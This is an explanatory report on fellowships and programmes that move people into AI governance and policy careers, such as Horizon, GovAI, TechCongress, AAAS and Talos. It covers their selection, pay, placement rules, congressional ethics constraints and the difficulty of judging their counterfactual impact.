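# Programmes that move people into AI governance and policy careers, and how their results are judged

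## What are these programmes, and what gap are they meant to fill?

AI governance fellowships are fixed-term, usually paid programmes that prepare people for work on AI policy. "AI governance" covers the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the work of designing them. Non-profits run most of the programmes. Some teach, some pay for a few months of research, and the best known pay a fellow's salary during a one- or two-year placement at a host organisation (a government office, think tank or international body). Much of the money has come from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many of its donors prioritise risks from advanced AI. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is funded mainly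 by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Max Katz was in the first class of Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship. He holds a PhD in physics, does research in computational astrophysics, and worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, where he helped the US Department of Energy use its supercomputers for science. In 2022 he joined the office of Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, to work on technology and energy and to support the Senate AI Caucus. The biography that Open Philanthropy published at the time lists no earlier job in policy. Open Philanthropy paid for the placement. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that grew out of the fellowship, later took over the payroll. By October 2023 it was paying a staffer in Heinrich's office, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

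Katz is a clearer example than the rest of the class. Of its 15 members, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. A third of them worked on biosecurity, not AI. Several already had policy careers. Joseph Keller, who went to the Brookings Institution, had been senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association, and before that a science-policy fellow at the National Science Foundation. Jess Rogers, a lawyer who went to the Pentagon, had worked on arms control at the State Department. Horizon still takes both newcomers to policy and people with experience in it. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), staff look for expertise in a technology and don't require policy experience.

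The mix matters because these programmes are judged by their counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Katz may well have spent more years at NVIDIA otherwise. Keller already worked in policy, with AI in his portfolio, so a fellowship probably had less to change.

### From first interest to a lasting job

Someone moving into AI governance or policy hears that the field exists, learns enough to follow its arguments, tests whether the work suits them, finds a first job, and then stays or leaves. Few programmes try to cover all of these stages.

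The Horizon Institute for Public Service has a separate offering for nearly every stage of a move into AI policy. Its careers newsletter, *Launchpad*, publishes interviews and advice for newcomers. With the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, Horizon runs a three-day workshop in Washington where people curious about AI policy hear from practitioners and meet hiring managers. Its Career Accelerator is part-time and remote, and suits someone who needs money and contacts to get through a transition of three to twelve months, or a graduate student who wants a policy project alongside their research. Horizon's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) directs anyone who mainly wants a full-time placement to the Horizon Fellowship instead. The think tank GovAI (2026) similarly divides its Washington programmes into a three-month, full-time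 fellowship for people building a career and a part-time programme for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks.

| Type of programme | Example | Stages it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Career guide or newsletter | Horizon's *Launchpad* | Hearing of the field, learning |
| Short workshop | Horizon and FAI's workshop | Learning, testing fit |
| Part-time career support | Horizon's Career Accelerator | Testing fit, first job |
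| Research fellowship | GovAI's three-month fellowship | Learning, testing fit |
| Placement fellowship | Horizon Fellowship | Testing fit, first job |
| Part-time course for serving staff | GovAI's US AI Policy Program | Learning, staying |

The rows overlap. An effective altruism opportunities board lists the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under building skills and testing fit, although a year in a Senate office is also a job. This overlap makes successes harder to count. A fellow who tries policy for a year, dislikes it and goes back to engineering has had a useful test of fit, but will look like a failure in any retention figure.

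People also pass through several programmes in turn. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (2026) reports that many who attended the workshop went on to the Horizon Fellowship, the Accelerator or FAI's own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists a man in the current class who had built neural networks at NASA, worked at the Foreign Office and finished a GovAI fellowship before he arrived. He counts as a fellow of both GovAI and IAPS, so neither can take full credit for his move into AI policy.

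### How short is the expertise?

The argument for this spending is that governments lack people who understand AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service says the US government "often struggles to find and retain the requisite technical expertise". In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation written for donors, the charity adviser Founders Pledge puts the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government below 1%. It blames slow hiring, procedures that outsiders find hard to navigate, and pay far below private-sector rates.

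That percentage is low, but it measures only supply, not how many government posts would suit an AI researcher or how many of those are vacant. A Senate office reading a draft bill on chip exports may get more help from a good lawyer with a year of technical reading than from someone who trains models. Founders Pledge was also making a case for donations.

Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and runs Horizon, helped to hire staff in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He found that many people who knew the technology had no record in policy, which made them risky to hire, and that it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, he plays down pay as the obstacle. He argues that plenty of technical people would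 accept a public salary, but that they and the hiring managers come from different worlds and don't find each other. If he is right, a placement works mainly as a long trial in which the office has a year or more to judge an unfamiliar kind of candidate, and a donor bears the cost of a mistake.

In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, was advertising for a fellow to work only on AI in his office. Irwin (2026) reported in a news article, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, that until then no staffer employed directly by a House member appeared to have that brief. In other offices, AI is one of several issues an aide covers. Technical knowledge mostly comes from committee staff, who prepare briefings that a member's own aides then adapt to the member's priorities. Moran does not sit on the committees that handle major AI bills and employ such staff,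 which helps explain why he wanted his own expert.

Irwin's count covers only staff "employed directly", so it leaves out people on outside payrolls. Two months earlier, for example, the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, had named a senior fellow for AI policy to serve in the office of Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat (O'Keefe 2026, *PPI Names Astri Kimball Van Dyke Senior Fellow for Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The finding therefore shows how little of their own staffing House members had devoted to AI, but some offices may still have had full-time AI help. Free fellows may even be one reason members had not hired anybody, though Irwin's report doesn't establish whether they are.

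Congress is also short of AI tools and technical advice. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026), an NPR report, says that Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the regulatory debate. Congress once had its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which began work in 1974 and was shut by House Speaker Newt Gingrich in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, the writer Max Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding it. He points out that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Zwetsloot also thinks government needs permanent in-house capacity, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are too small to meet the need and are not a long-term solution by themselves.

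Neil Chilson takes a more critical view of this gap. A former software engineer who went to law school and became chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, he now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. In a May 2026 interview published by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, he argues that engineers used to give up so much by moving into policy that those who felt fine about technology stayed in industry, leaving the pessimists to make the move. He says they also tend to expect a law to execute like code, forgetting that a state attorney general may read a definition differently from the person who drafted it. Chilson thinks Horizon's support reduces the problem. But if he is even partly right, the number of technologists in government is a poor measure of the quality of its decisions.

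Many people want to work in AI policy. For 2025–26, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) chose six people from more than 230 for the AI strand of its policy fellowship, including an engineering professor who went to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office (Wood, 2025). Mason-Williams (2025) recalls in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* that the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe, picked 20 fellows from thousands of applicants. That figure is one fellow's account, and many of the applicants may have been unsuitable. Still, these odds suggest that the shortage is more of paid posts and ways into them than of people who would like the work.

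### How the programmes grew

Scientific societies were sending researchers to Congress long before anyone offered an AI fellowship. American Physical Society fellows get two weeks of orientation, interview with congressional offices, and then spend a year in the office they choose (Johnson, 2023). One moved from a Tennessee congressman's office to an AAAS fellowship at the State Department's office for emerging technology. TechCongress does much the same for technologists. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows in Congress, 35 of whom had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Another 15 fellows, its 16th cohort, went to House and Senate offices in 2026 (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*).

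These older schemes took up AI when Congress did. In September 2023, six AAAS fellows, some of them from Microsoft, Meta and Google, were starting year-long AI posts in the Senate. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists Senator Heinrich's office among the hosts. A year later, AAAS sent Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz (2024), to a Senate Appropriations subcommittee to work on energy technologies and the use of AI. According to IFP's *Dan Turner-Evans*, he has since joined a think tank as a fellow in metascience, the study of how research works. He stayed in policy, but his title is no longer about AI, and whether that counts as a success depends on what the programme was for.

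Organisations devoted to AI policy came later. GovAI began as a research group at Yale University in 2016 and was one of the first think tanks on the subject. CSET followed in 2019, with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. At CSET, Zwetsloot kept meeting technical people he wanted to send to a training programme, but he found few programmes. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis, since he had never run a non-profit and had no legal entity to run it through. Katz's class of 2022 was the trial. Horizon then became a separate organisation, as planned from the start. The European scheme now called Talos began at about the same time.

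These programmes have grown quickly since 2025. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advert that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and had a further 35 in training or placement in 2026, its largest cohort yet and more than twice the size of the first. In another advert, from early 2026, it planned one or two fellowship rounds that year, at least three or four rounds of workshops and two of the Accelerator. GovAI announced a permanent Washington office in November 2026. It had taken 13 fellows there in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026, and it hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. The programmes are still small compared with the institutions they serve. Horizon's 35 fellows are spread across Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, and Congress alone has 535 voting members.

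### What an assessment has to answer

Whether such a programme works depends on whether its fellows get jobs in AI governance and policy, whether they would have got them anyway, and whether someone else would have done those jobs just as well.

The first answer is on record for Katz, who went to work for a senator. The second is harder because a physicist who wanted a year in Congress could also have applied to AAAS or the American Physical Society. Even a firm wish to leave NVIDIA would therefore not make the Open Philanthropy money decisive. On the third, Heinrich's office had a AAAS scientist working on AI by September 2023, so another fellow might have filled Katz's position if he had stayed at NVIDIA. An assessment would need an estimate of how much better or worse that person would have been.

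## How do programmes place people in policy jobs?

Fellows who applied for the Horizon Fellowship in August 2026 can expect to start work in Washington in the spring or summer of 2027. Selection takes about three months, training runs from January to March, and fellows spend April and May looking for a host. The full-time salary starts with the placement, so fellows need other support or savings until then. Horizon keeps the training part-time and remote so that they can continue a job or degree course. It also offers experienced professionals a faster route into the executive branch, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship.

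### Getting into the Horizon Fellowship

Applicants to the Horizon Institute for Public Service answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Horizon accepts expertise that comes from a job, a degree, research, policy writing or "deep self-study", and its past fellows include historians and doctors as well as engineers. CVs from such varied applicants are hard to compare, but the work test at least gives Horizon a common basis for judging them. The screening also saves effort for the organisations that host fellows, since they interview only applicants who have passed it.

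Applicants choose one of three tracks (executive branch, Congress or think tank) and one of three levels. Pay depends on the level.

| Level | Typical background | First term | Salary, 2026 cohort | Salary, 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years' work, no PhD | 6 months | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 or more years' work, or a PhD | 12 months | $113,000 | $130,000 |
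| Senior fellow | 12 or more years' work, with leadership experience | 12 months | Did not exist | $190,000 or more |

These are annual rates, and fellows at every level may get a second term. The 2027 cohort also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service offered the 35 fellows in its 2026 cohort $15,000 towards health care.

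Pay for the middle grade rose by 15% in a year and pay for the junior grade by 4%. A new grade that starts at $190,000 suggests that pay matters to people twelve years into a career, who probably have more to give up, although Zwetsloot played it down as an obstacle in 2023.

Horizon places junior fellows only at think tanks, so a new graduate can't use the programme to go straight into a Senate office. According to a notice on a Rutgers jobs board, fellows must also be eligible to work in the United States, live in the Washington area during the placement and be free to start by August 2027. Horizon does not require every fellow to be a US citizen, although some executive branch posts need a security clearance.

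### Training and finding a host

The ten weeks of training cover how the federal government works, how to write a policy memo and how to analyse a policy. A machine-learning engineer may know exactly how a company tests a model but not which committee would handle a bill about it. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of people who work on technology policy. These introductions may be more useful than the lessons for fellows from outside the city, who have to persuade one of these offices to take them a few weeks later.

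Horizon's fellows decide which organisations to approach rather than being assigned to a host. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the fellow and the host compare the fellow's interests with the host's needs. The placement is funded only if they agree.

Horizon says its matching rate is nearly 100% and most fellows get several offers. A host has to provide a supervisor and useful work but doesn't have to pay a salary, so it might take a fellow it would not have hired with its own money.

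Once the placement starts, the host supervises and directs the work without Horizon's involvement, so fellows' work varies a good deal. Horizon's examples in the Chronicle interview included auditing AI tools for equity and working on technology infrastructure in Africa. Fellows can change hosts after the first year, for instance from a think tank to Congress. Starting at a think tank could suit a newcomer, who would then arrive at a congressional office with a year of published policy work.

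### The models: TechCongress and AAAS

Open Philanthropy designed the pilot to closely resemble TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships. It planned similar training and help with matching and targeted much the same government offices, but added think tanks as hosts. It particularly wanted applicants who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity. Horizon's call for 2027 does not mention this preference.

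TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes two fellowships, whose lengths include optional extensions: an 11-month one for people with two to six years' experience and a 13-month one for those with at least eight. Applicants write two essays and a technology policy memo, and attach a CV with their name removed because the first round of review is anonymous. Two interviews follow. The programme looks for people who understand how technology works and can explain it to those who don't, but it does not require a computer science degree.

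TechCongress fellows move to Washington before they have a host office, whereas Horizon fellows know where they will work before they move. The first three weeks are a full-time orientation. TechCongress (2026) reports that in January 2026 its 16 new fellows learned to write memos and plan committee hearings, and toured the Congressional Research Service. Former fellows discussed their own work on bills about algorithmic accountability and national data privacy. Congressional offices met the new fellows at a launch event at the end of the orientation, and interviews ran through February and March. Equal numbers of fellows go to Democratic and Republican offices. Some Horizon fellows joined the launch event and a tour of Capitol Hill, so the two programmes share some contacts.

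The AAAS fellowships require a science doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering and three years of professional experience, and they take only US citizens. Fellows spend a year in the executive branch or Congress. They can then renew, and partner societies sponsor some of the posts, according to a guide from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. TechCongress also requires citizenship, except for people who came to the country as children and qualify for the federal DACA scheme. Horizon is therefore open to some people whom neither of the others would accept, such as a lawyer without a science degree or a foreign researcher with a work permit. A US citizen with a science doctorate could apply to all three.

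### How an outsider can work in a federal agency

US law bars federal officials from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies, so an agency generally needs specific legal authority to use a worker whom somebody else pays. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides one such authority. Congress passed it mainly to strengthen state and local government, and in the early years most assignments sent federal officials out to do work such as advising mayors and training state legislators. Congress opened the scheme to some non-profits in 1978. Agencies now use it largely to bring in expertise that they can't easily hire.

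The agency, the outside employer and the employee sign a written agreement for an assignment of up to two years, which they can extend by up to two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. The employee either takes a temporary federal appointment or goes on "detail", which means working at the agency while still employed by the outside organisation.

Under the regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, a non-profit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to provide services such as advice, research or education on public management to governments or universities. A federal agency must certify that the non-profit meets this requirement. The person must also have worked for the organisation in a career position for at least 90 days.

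*Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that people on these assignments made up 12.3% of the National Science Foundation's staff in 2022, and put the share at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at about half. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved 32 assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, 18 of them for people from employers other than universities. Some assignees have held senior posts, including head of the National AI Initiative under President Biden. The article describes assignees as "neither fully in nor fully out of government". GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the scheme, lacks complete and accurate data on it, so there is no reliable total.

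Horizon lists DARPA among its past hosts, but its call for applicants does not name the legal authority under which its agency fellows work. The published timetable fits poorly with the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which requires assignees to have worked for the sending organisation for at least 90 days. A fellow who joined Horizon's payroll on the first day of the placement would not qualify. Horizon could employ people earlier, or agencies could use some other arrangement. In 2020, for example, the White House science office counted five fellows separately from its four assignees under the Act.

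The Act would also be an odd basis for a programme meant to start careers. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent appointments, and warns that the scheme is "not to be used as a mechanism to facilitate career changes". Assignees are supposed to return to their old employer, and the agreement should guarantee them their former job or a comparable one. That guarantee protects a professor on leave from a university, but it would do little for someone whose only job at the non-profit was the fellowship.

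Many of the laws on federal employees' conduct also apply to assignees. For example, they may not take part in a matter in which their outside employer has a financial interest. They can lead projects and assign work, but can't carry out federal employees' annual performance reviews or discipline anyone.

### What the House and Senate allow

In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements what members receive for running their offices. The House Ethics Committee soon decided that free labour was another form of this private support. In a 1990 letter, which it still publishes, the committee recalled that the commission that recommended the ban had concluded that companies and businessmen should not pay for the House's official business.

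The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes a conditional exception for fellowships. An office may accept a fellow if the programme is mainly of educational benefit to that person and gives no undue advantage to special interests. An organisation unconnected with the office must run the programme and be willing to confirm in writing that it sponsors the fellow. Members can choose their fellows, but they and their staff may not raise money for a programme that places people in their own offices. They also may not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor.

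In the manual's examples, a committee may take a scientist whose pharmaceutical company still pays her, provided she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. A member may also take a foreign visiting fellow who lives on a stipend from an educational programme, if the work doesn't benefit the programme or the fellow's home country. The second case is closer to a Horizon placement, because the fellowship pays the fellow, rather than an old employer. A fellow may not have business cards that suggest the House employs them.

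The Senate has a similar educational test, which the supervising senator applies. Its definition of a fellow is broader than the House's, which refers to mid-career employees on their usual pay. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) expressly includes anyone on a fellowship sponsored by an outside body such as a foundation. A person who works full-time for more than 90 days in a calendar year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

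The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* also requires the supervisor of an outside-paid fellow to tell the ethics committee who pays the fellow and how much. The supervisor must report this when the fellow starts, at the end of every quarter and when the fellow leaves. The House has no equivalent rule, according to *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, an article from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Well-paid Senate fellows must also file their own financial disclosure reports. The salary threshold in 2021 was $132,552, which a senior Horizon fellow's pay would easily exceed.

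Many offices want fellows because they need the help, which fits awkwardly with the educational test. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows work much like regular congressional staff. They read bills, meet interest groups, advise colleagues on technology and sometimes help to organise hearings. It also defines a successful fellow mainly by what the person learns, and warns that getting a bill passed during a fellowship is rare. Both descriptions can be true, because a year of staff work is educational. But an office that relied on one fellow after another to do a permanent job would find it harder to call the arrangement mainly educational.

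### The Talos Fellowship

Talos trains about 50 fellows a year through an eight-week online course and a week in Brussels. The Talos Network then matches only its "top fellows" with paid placements, so fellows face a second selection after they are admitted. At Horizon, nearly everyone who gets into the fellowship gets a placement.

The course is a reading group with a weekly guest speaker, and participants also write a policy brief. Mason-Williams, who took it in spring 2025 alongside a PhD, recalls sessions on global regulation, the geopolitics of AI and the governance of computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model around then, and the group debated what it meant for technology and finance. In Brussels the fellows heard from campaign groups, think tanks and officials at the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. They also practised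 pitching a policy, and ended the week in a square where people who work in EU policy meet for drinks.

He mentions no placement of his own. He later organised events for Talos alumni in London. He also wrote a paper arguing that AI policy needs more reproducible research and presented it at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. For him, the programme served as a short course and a source of contacts.

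Fellows who get a placement spend four to six months at a host organisation, and Talos pays them instead of the host. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took three fellows in October 2025, according to its *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025). One, who had measured people's resilience to misinformation at the University of Antwerp, joined the think tank's work on AI scenarios. The other two joined its advanced AI team, one from machine learning and the other from economics and public policy.

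In an appeal to donors, Talos names 13 hosts, of which 12 are think tanks or other non-governmental organisations and one is OECD.AI, part of an intergovernmental body. The list is incomplete and includes no government offices, but Talos alumni have gone on to work for the European Commission and the UK's AI Security Institute. Talos says that some institutions are wary of staff whose pay comes entirely from one American donor, and that legal or internal rules can prevent them from accepting such staff. It has been looking for other donors to fund government placements, but says it doesn't know whether these would achieve more than placements at think tanks.

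Talos strongly prefers EU citizens, because some of the most important jobs are closed to others. Applicants need a first degree. Talos also planned a separate Policy Leaders Programme, starting in 2026, with 12-month senior placements for people with ten or more years' experience. It argues that such people could step straight into senior posts or found new organisations, but find it particularly hard to change jobs in mid-career. Hosts had told Talos in early conversations that a shortage of experienced staff was a major bottleneck. When it announced the programme, Talos called the idea untested and acknowledged that senior fellows might achieve less than it hoped.

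### From a placement to a permanent job

By the end of a placement, the host's staff have read the fellow's memos and seen how they handle changing deadlines. The fellow knows who is about to leave and which offices are hiring. If the host has no vacancy, its staff can recommend the fellow to an employer that does. A think tank fellow may also have published reports that any employer can read. Much of the work in a senator's office stays private, so a fellow there depends more on references.

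Rahul Hebbar spent 2025 as a TechCongress fellow with the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and was one of five fellows from that year's group who moved into full-time congressional jobs. Halfway through the year, TechCongress brings the fellows together to discuss the job search, and towards the end it pays for sessions with a career coach. By its own estimate, about a third of fellows stay in government, while a third go to think tanks or civil society groups and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy.

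Talos says its placements significantly increase a fellow's chances of getting an influential job in AI policy. That is plausible, but Talos gives placements to the fellows it rates most highly, who would probably have done better on the job market anyway. A simple comparison of fellows with and without a placement would mix up the effect of the placement with the effect of choosing stronger fellows.

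Fellows find it hardest to stay on at federal agencies. Since January 2025 the president has ordered agencies to shrink their workforces and restrict hiring, with exemptions for areas such as national security, as GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes* describes. An agency could therefore be unable to hire a fellow it wants to keep. A think tank faces no such order, but it has to find money for the salary once the programme stops paying.

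Free fellows may also give think tanks less reason to hire, as they may have done in the House. Talos reports that many of its partners have taken fellows from every cohort since 2022 and see the programme as their best source of full-time recruits. Their repeat hosting shows that they find the fellows useful, but not that they hire them, since some may be content to replace one free researcher with another every six months.

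## How do research fellowships, courses and career advice work?

GovAI pays its fellows to work on AI policy for three months, then they have to find a job themselves. They finish with a research project, some contacts and a better idea of whether the work suits them, whereas a Horizon fellow typically finishes with a year's work in a real office and a supervisor who can vouch for it. Courses and career advisers take much less time, so people can use them without leaving their jobs.

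### GovAI's seasonal fellowships

The fellowships run in London and Washington. Fellows on the research track choose their own topic, and GovAI pairs each with a supervisor from its staff or wider network. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal. They spend the other ten weeks working on a report, journal article, op-ed or blog post. They meet their supervisor every week, question visiting experts, attend seminars and comment on each other's drafts. Ten weeks is enough for a decent policy memo, but someone new to the subject would struggle to finish a journal article in that time.

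GovAI now plans for about 20 fellows at a time in Washington, up from 17 in summer 2026, with one research manager for roughly every ten fellows. According to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), some of the summer fellows took up subjects entirely new to them, while others extended their earlier work. A fellow who arrives with a half-finished paper may well produce a better report than one who is new to the subject and still learn less, so the quality of the research is a poor guide to how much the fellowship changed anyone.

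Selection for GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* takes about as long as the fellowship itself. Candidates applied by 12 July 2026 and could expect a decision in October. Those who got past the written application took a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning, then a paid work test, and finally an interview with reference checks. GovAI does not require a degree and welcomes promising undergraduates to its Washington programme.

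GovAI pays fellows £12,000 in London and $21,000 in Washington, and provides a desk, weekday lunches and help with travel. The Washington stipend is equivalent to $84,000 a year, slightly more than Horizon pays its junior fellows. But the fellowship lasts only three months, so leaving a permanent job for it is riskier than leaving one for a 12-month placement. GovAI may let congressional staff, think tank researchers and other Washington professionals do the fellowship part-time at proportionate pay. It can sponsor short work visas in London but not in Washington, where fellows must already have the right to work.

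London fellows can instead take an applied track, which pays the same stipend and prepares them for jobs in areas such as operations, communications and policy engagement.

### IAPS, ERA and the Federation of American Scientists

Fellows at IAPS also work full-time for three months, but most join a project their supervisor has already started. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* allows only a limited number of independent proposals. A newcomer probably learns more about everyday policy work this way, but outsiders will find it harder to tell which part of the result is the fellow's. Everyone spends the first two weeks in Washington, and can then stay there, move to the London office or work remotely.

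The IAPS stipend for spring 2027 is $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, up from $15,000 and $22,000 in summer 2026. Fellows based in Washington or London get another $3,000, so an ordinary fellow in Washington gets $21,000, the same as a GovAI fellow. IAPS is also expanding, from 28 fellows in 2026 to as many as 45. More than half of the last cohort extended their fellowship by 4 to 12 weeks, perhaps because three months was too short for their projects or because many of them had no job to go to.

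IAPS admits people at very different career stages. Its 2026 class includes a second-year undergraduate and Yvette Bourcicot, formerly a principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army. Bourcicot worked with The Future Society, a non-profit, on implementing state AI safety laws. Another fellow, Ben Carroll, already works at the UK AI Security Institute, where he leads partnerships with national security bodies. If IAPS measured success by how many of its alumni had jobs in AI policy, it would count Carroll as a success because of the job he already has, and might well count the undergraduate as a failure for returning to their degree.

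ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, according to its *Alumni outcomes*. ERA gives each fellow responsibility for a specific research problem. Its alumni work in technical AI safety as well as governance, so the total is a poor measure of how many people it has prepared for policy jobs. Claire Dennis joined in 2023 after a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton and studied the United Nations' possible role in governing AI. She later held a one-year visiting post at GovAI as a research scholar, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA's list of alumni employers still has her at GovAI, which shows how quickly such lists go out of date.

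The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, wants fellows in its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* to get a policy adopted. Applicants need a concrete proposal and some idea of who would have to act on it. From September 2026 to February 2027, fellows spend about five hours a week writing a policy memo and seeking support for it. FAS provides a mentor, training and a retreat in California, and fellows present their memos to policymakers at a final event in Washington. The stipend is $5,000, and the fellow with the most specific and actionable memo and plan may receive another $1,000.

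The programme suits people with little policy experience who want to keep their jobs. FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that it attracted 3,700 applicants. The pay can't explain much of that interest, since it is roughly $50 an hour for a few hours a week. Many applicants could presumably join without giving up a salary, which removes one of the main costs of trying policy work.

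### Courses for newcomers and for people already in government

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, teaches AI governance online to people who may have no connection with policy, mainly through assigned reading and small-group discussion. GovAI's US AI Policy Program, for people already in policy jobs, lasts 12 weeks and takes about 60 hours. Each week, participants spend three hours on reading or podcasts and two hours in an evening session, at GovAI's Washington office or by video. The programme covers how companies develop general-purpose AI, the chips and energy it needs, its effects on the economy and national security, and current proposals for regulating it. Guest speakers have included White House science staff and people who helped draft AI bills.

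Participants don't need to cover AI in their current job, but they should want a career in technology or national security policy. Fellows and interns in government offices can also apply, so a Horizon fellow could take the course during a placement.

GovAI's course is free. To list it on a CV, participants must attend at least nine sessions, write a short memo or op-ed and pass an interview-based exam. The exam gives GovAI direct evidence of what its graduates know, which most of these programmes lack. But without a similar test at the start, GovAI can't tell how much of that knowledge came from the course. Three cohorts had finished by November 2026, and a fourth was due to finish in December.

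Because even a dinner can raise an ethics question, GovAI tries to keep the meal to $20 a head, asks participants to check that their employer allows it, and lets them pay for themselves or decline. FAI, the think tank that runs workshops with Horizon, offers a $1,500 stipend for a part-time fellowship of two to four hours a week, and also tells fellows to check with their ethics office. It has since opened applications for the winter 2027 cohort of its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, which is for policy professionals who want to understand very advanced AI and requires no technical background.

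Programmes for serving staff can be less competitive than those for outsiders. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, chose 26 people from just over 100 applicants for a course on AI and nuclear weapons, according to *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). That is about one in four, compared with roughly one in 40 for the AI strand of the AAAS fellowship. IST's course was for mid-career security specialists, many from the armed forces, government agencies and national laboratories. Few people fit that description, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that IST accepted weaker candidates.

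### Advice and money for a career change

Successif gives free career advice to mid-career and senior professionals who want to work on reducing risks from AI. By its own count, it has held more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 people, or about two each on average. Some clients probably had many more and others only one. Two sessions are enough to choose a direction and improve an application, but hardly enough to retrain anyone.

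When Successif launched its AI programme in 2023, it offered skills assessments, mock interviews, workshops, peer support and help finding suitable openings. It argued that experienced people could manage others, mentor younger colleagues and start work without years of study. BlueDot and GovAI already taught AI policy itself, so Successif planned modules on practical skills such as negotiating, giving media interviews and diagnosing a policy problem.

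Successif also warns its clients against too much training. It has seen people keep studying because that feels safer than applying for jobs and meeting potential employers. One client spoke to about 100 people before finding a suitable job. Another volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised the work, and was eventually invited to join an advisory board. Successif chose to share these success stories, so they don't show how often such persistence works. It says a single opening can attract over a thousand applicants.

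With so many applicants per job, good advice may mostly change who gets hired. Successif seems to have recognised this in 2023, when it published only part of its research on AI jobs, which includes common interview questions, to avoid helping "non-impact oriented individuals secure the same jobs". It evidently expects its clients to do the job better than the people they displace because of their motivation, but that would be hard to measure.

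Horizon's Career Accelerator combines advice with grants. The 2026–27 programme runs for nine months, from September to May. The Horizon Institute for Public Service assigns each participant a mentor, gives feedback on their applications, introduces them to hiring managers and advises them on matters such as security clearances. Optional training takes up to five hours a week for the first four to six weeks, and everything else usually takes less than two hours a week. Horizon sets no minimum education or experience for applicants, but it can't sponsor visas.

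In 2025, Horizon offered up to $50,000 towards a participant's costs, and by May 2026 it had raised the limit to $100,000. The money can support someone in an unpaid or badly paid policy job, or cover a course or a move to Washington for a particular opportunity. Applicants must justify the grant in a separate proposal of about 1,000 words, and Horizon may admit them to the programme but refuse the grant. When the grant supports someone in an unpaid think tank post, it is similar to a placement, except that the participant chose and found the post.

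Few people can expect anything near $100,000. The programme's first two cohorts had more than 60 people in total, and an advert for a director described the job as expanding it to between 100 and 150 participants a year, with at least $1 million in annual grants. If grants totalled $1 million, Horizon would pay an average of about $7,000 to $10,000 per participant.

### Comparing the programmes

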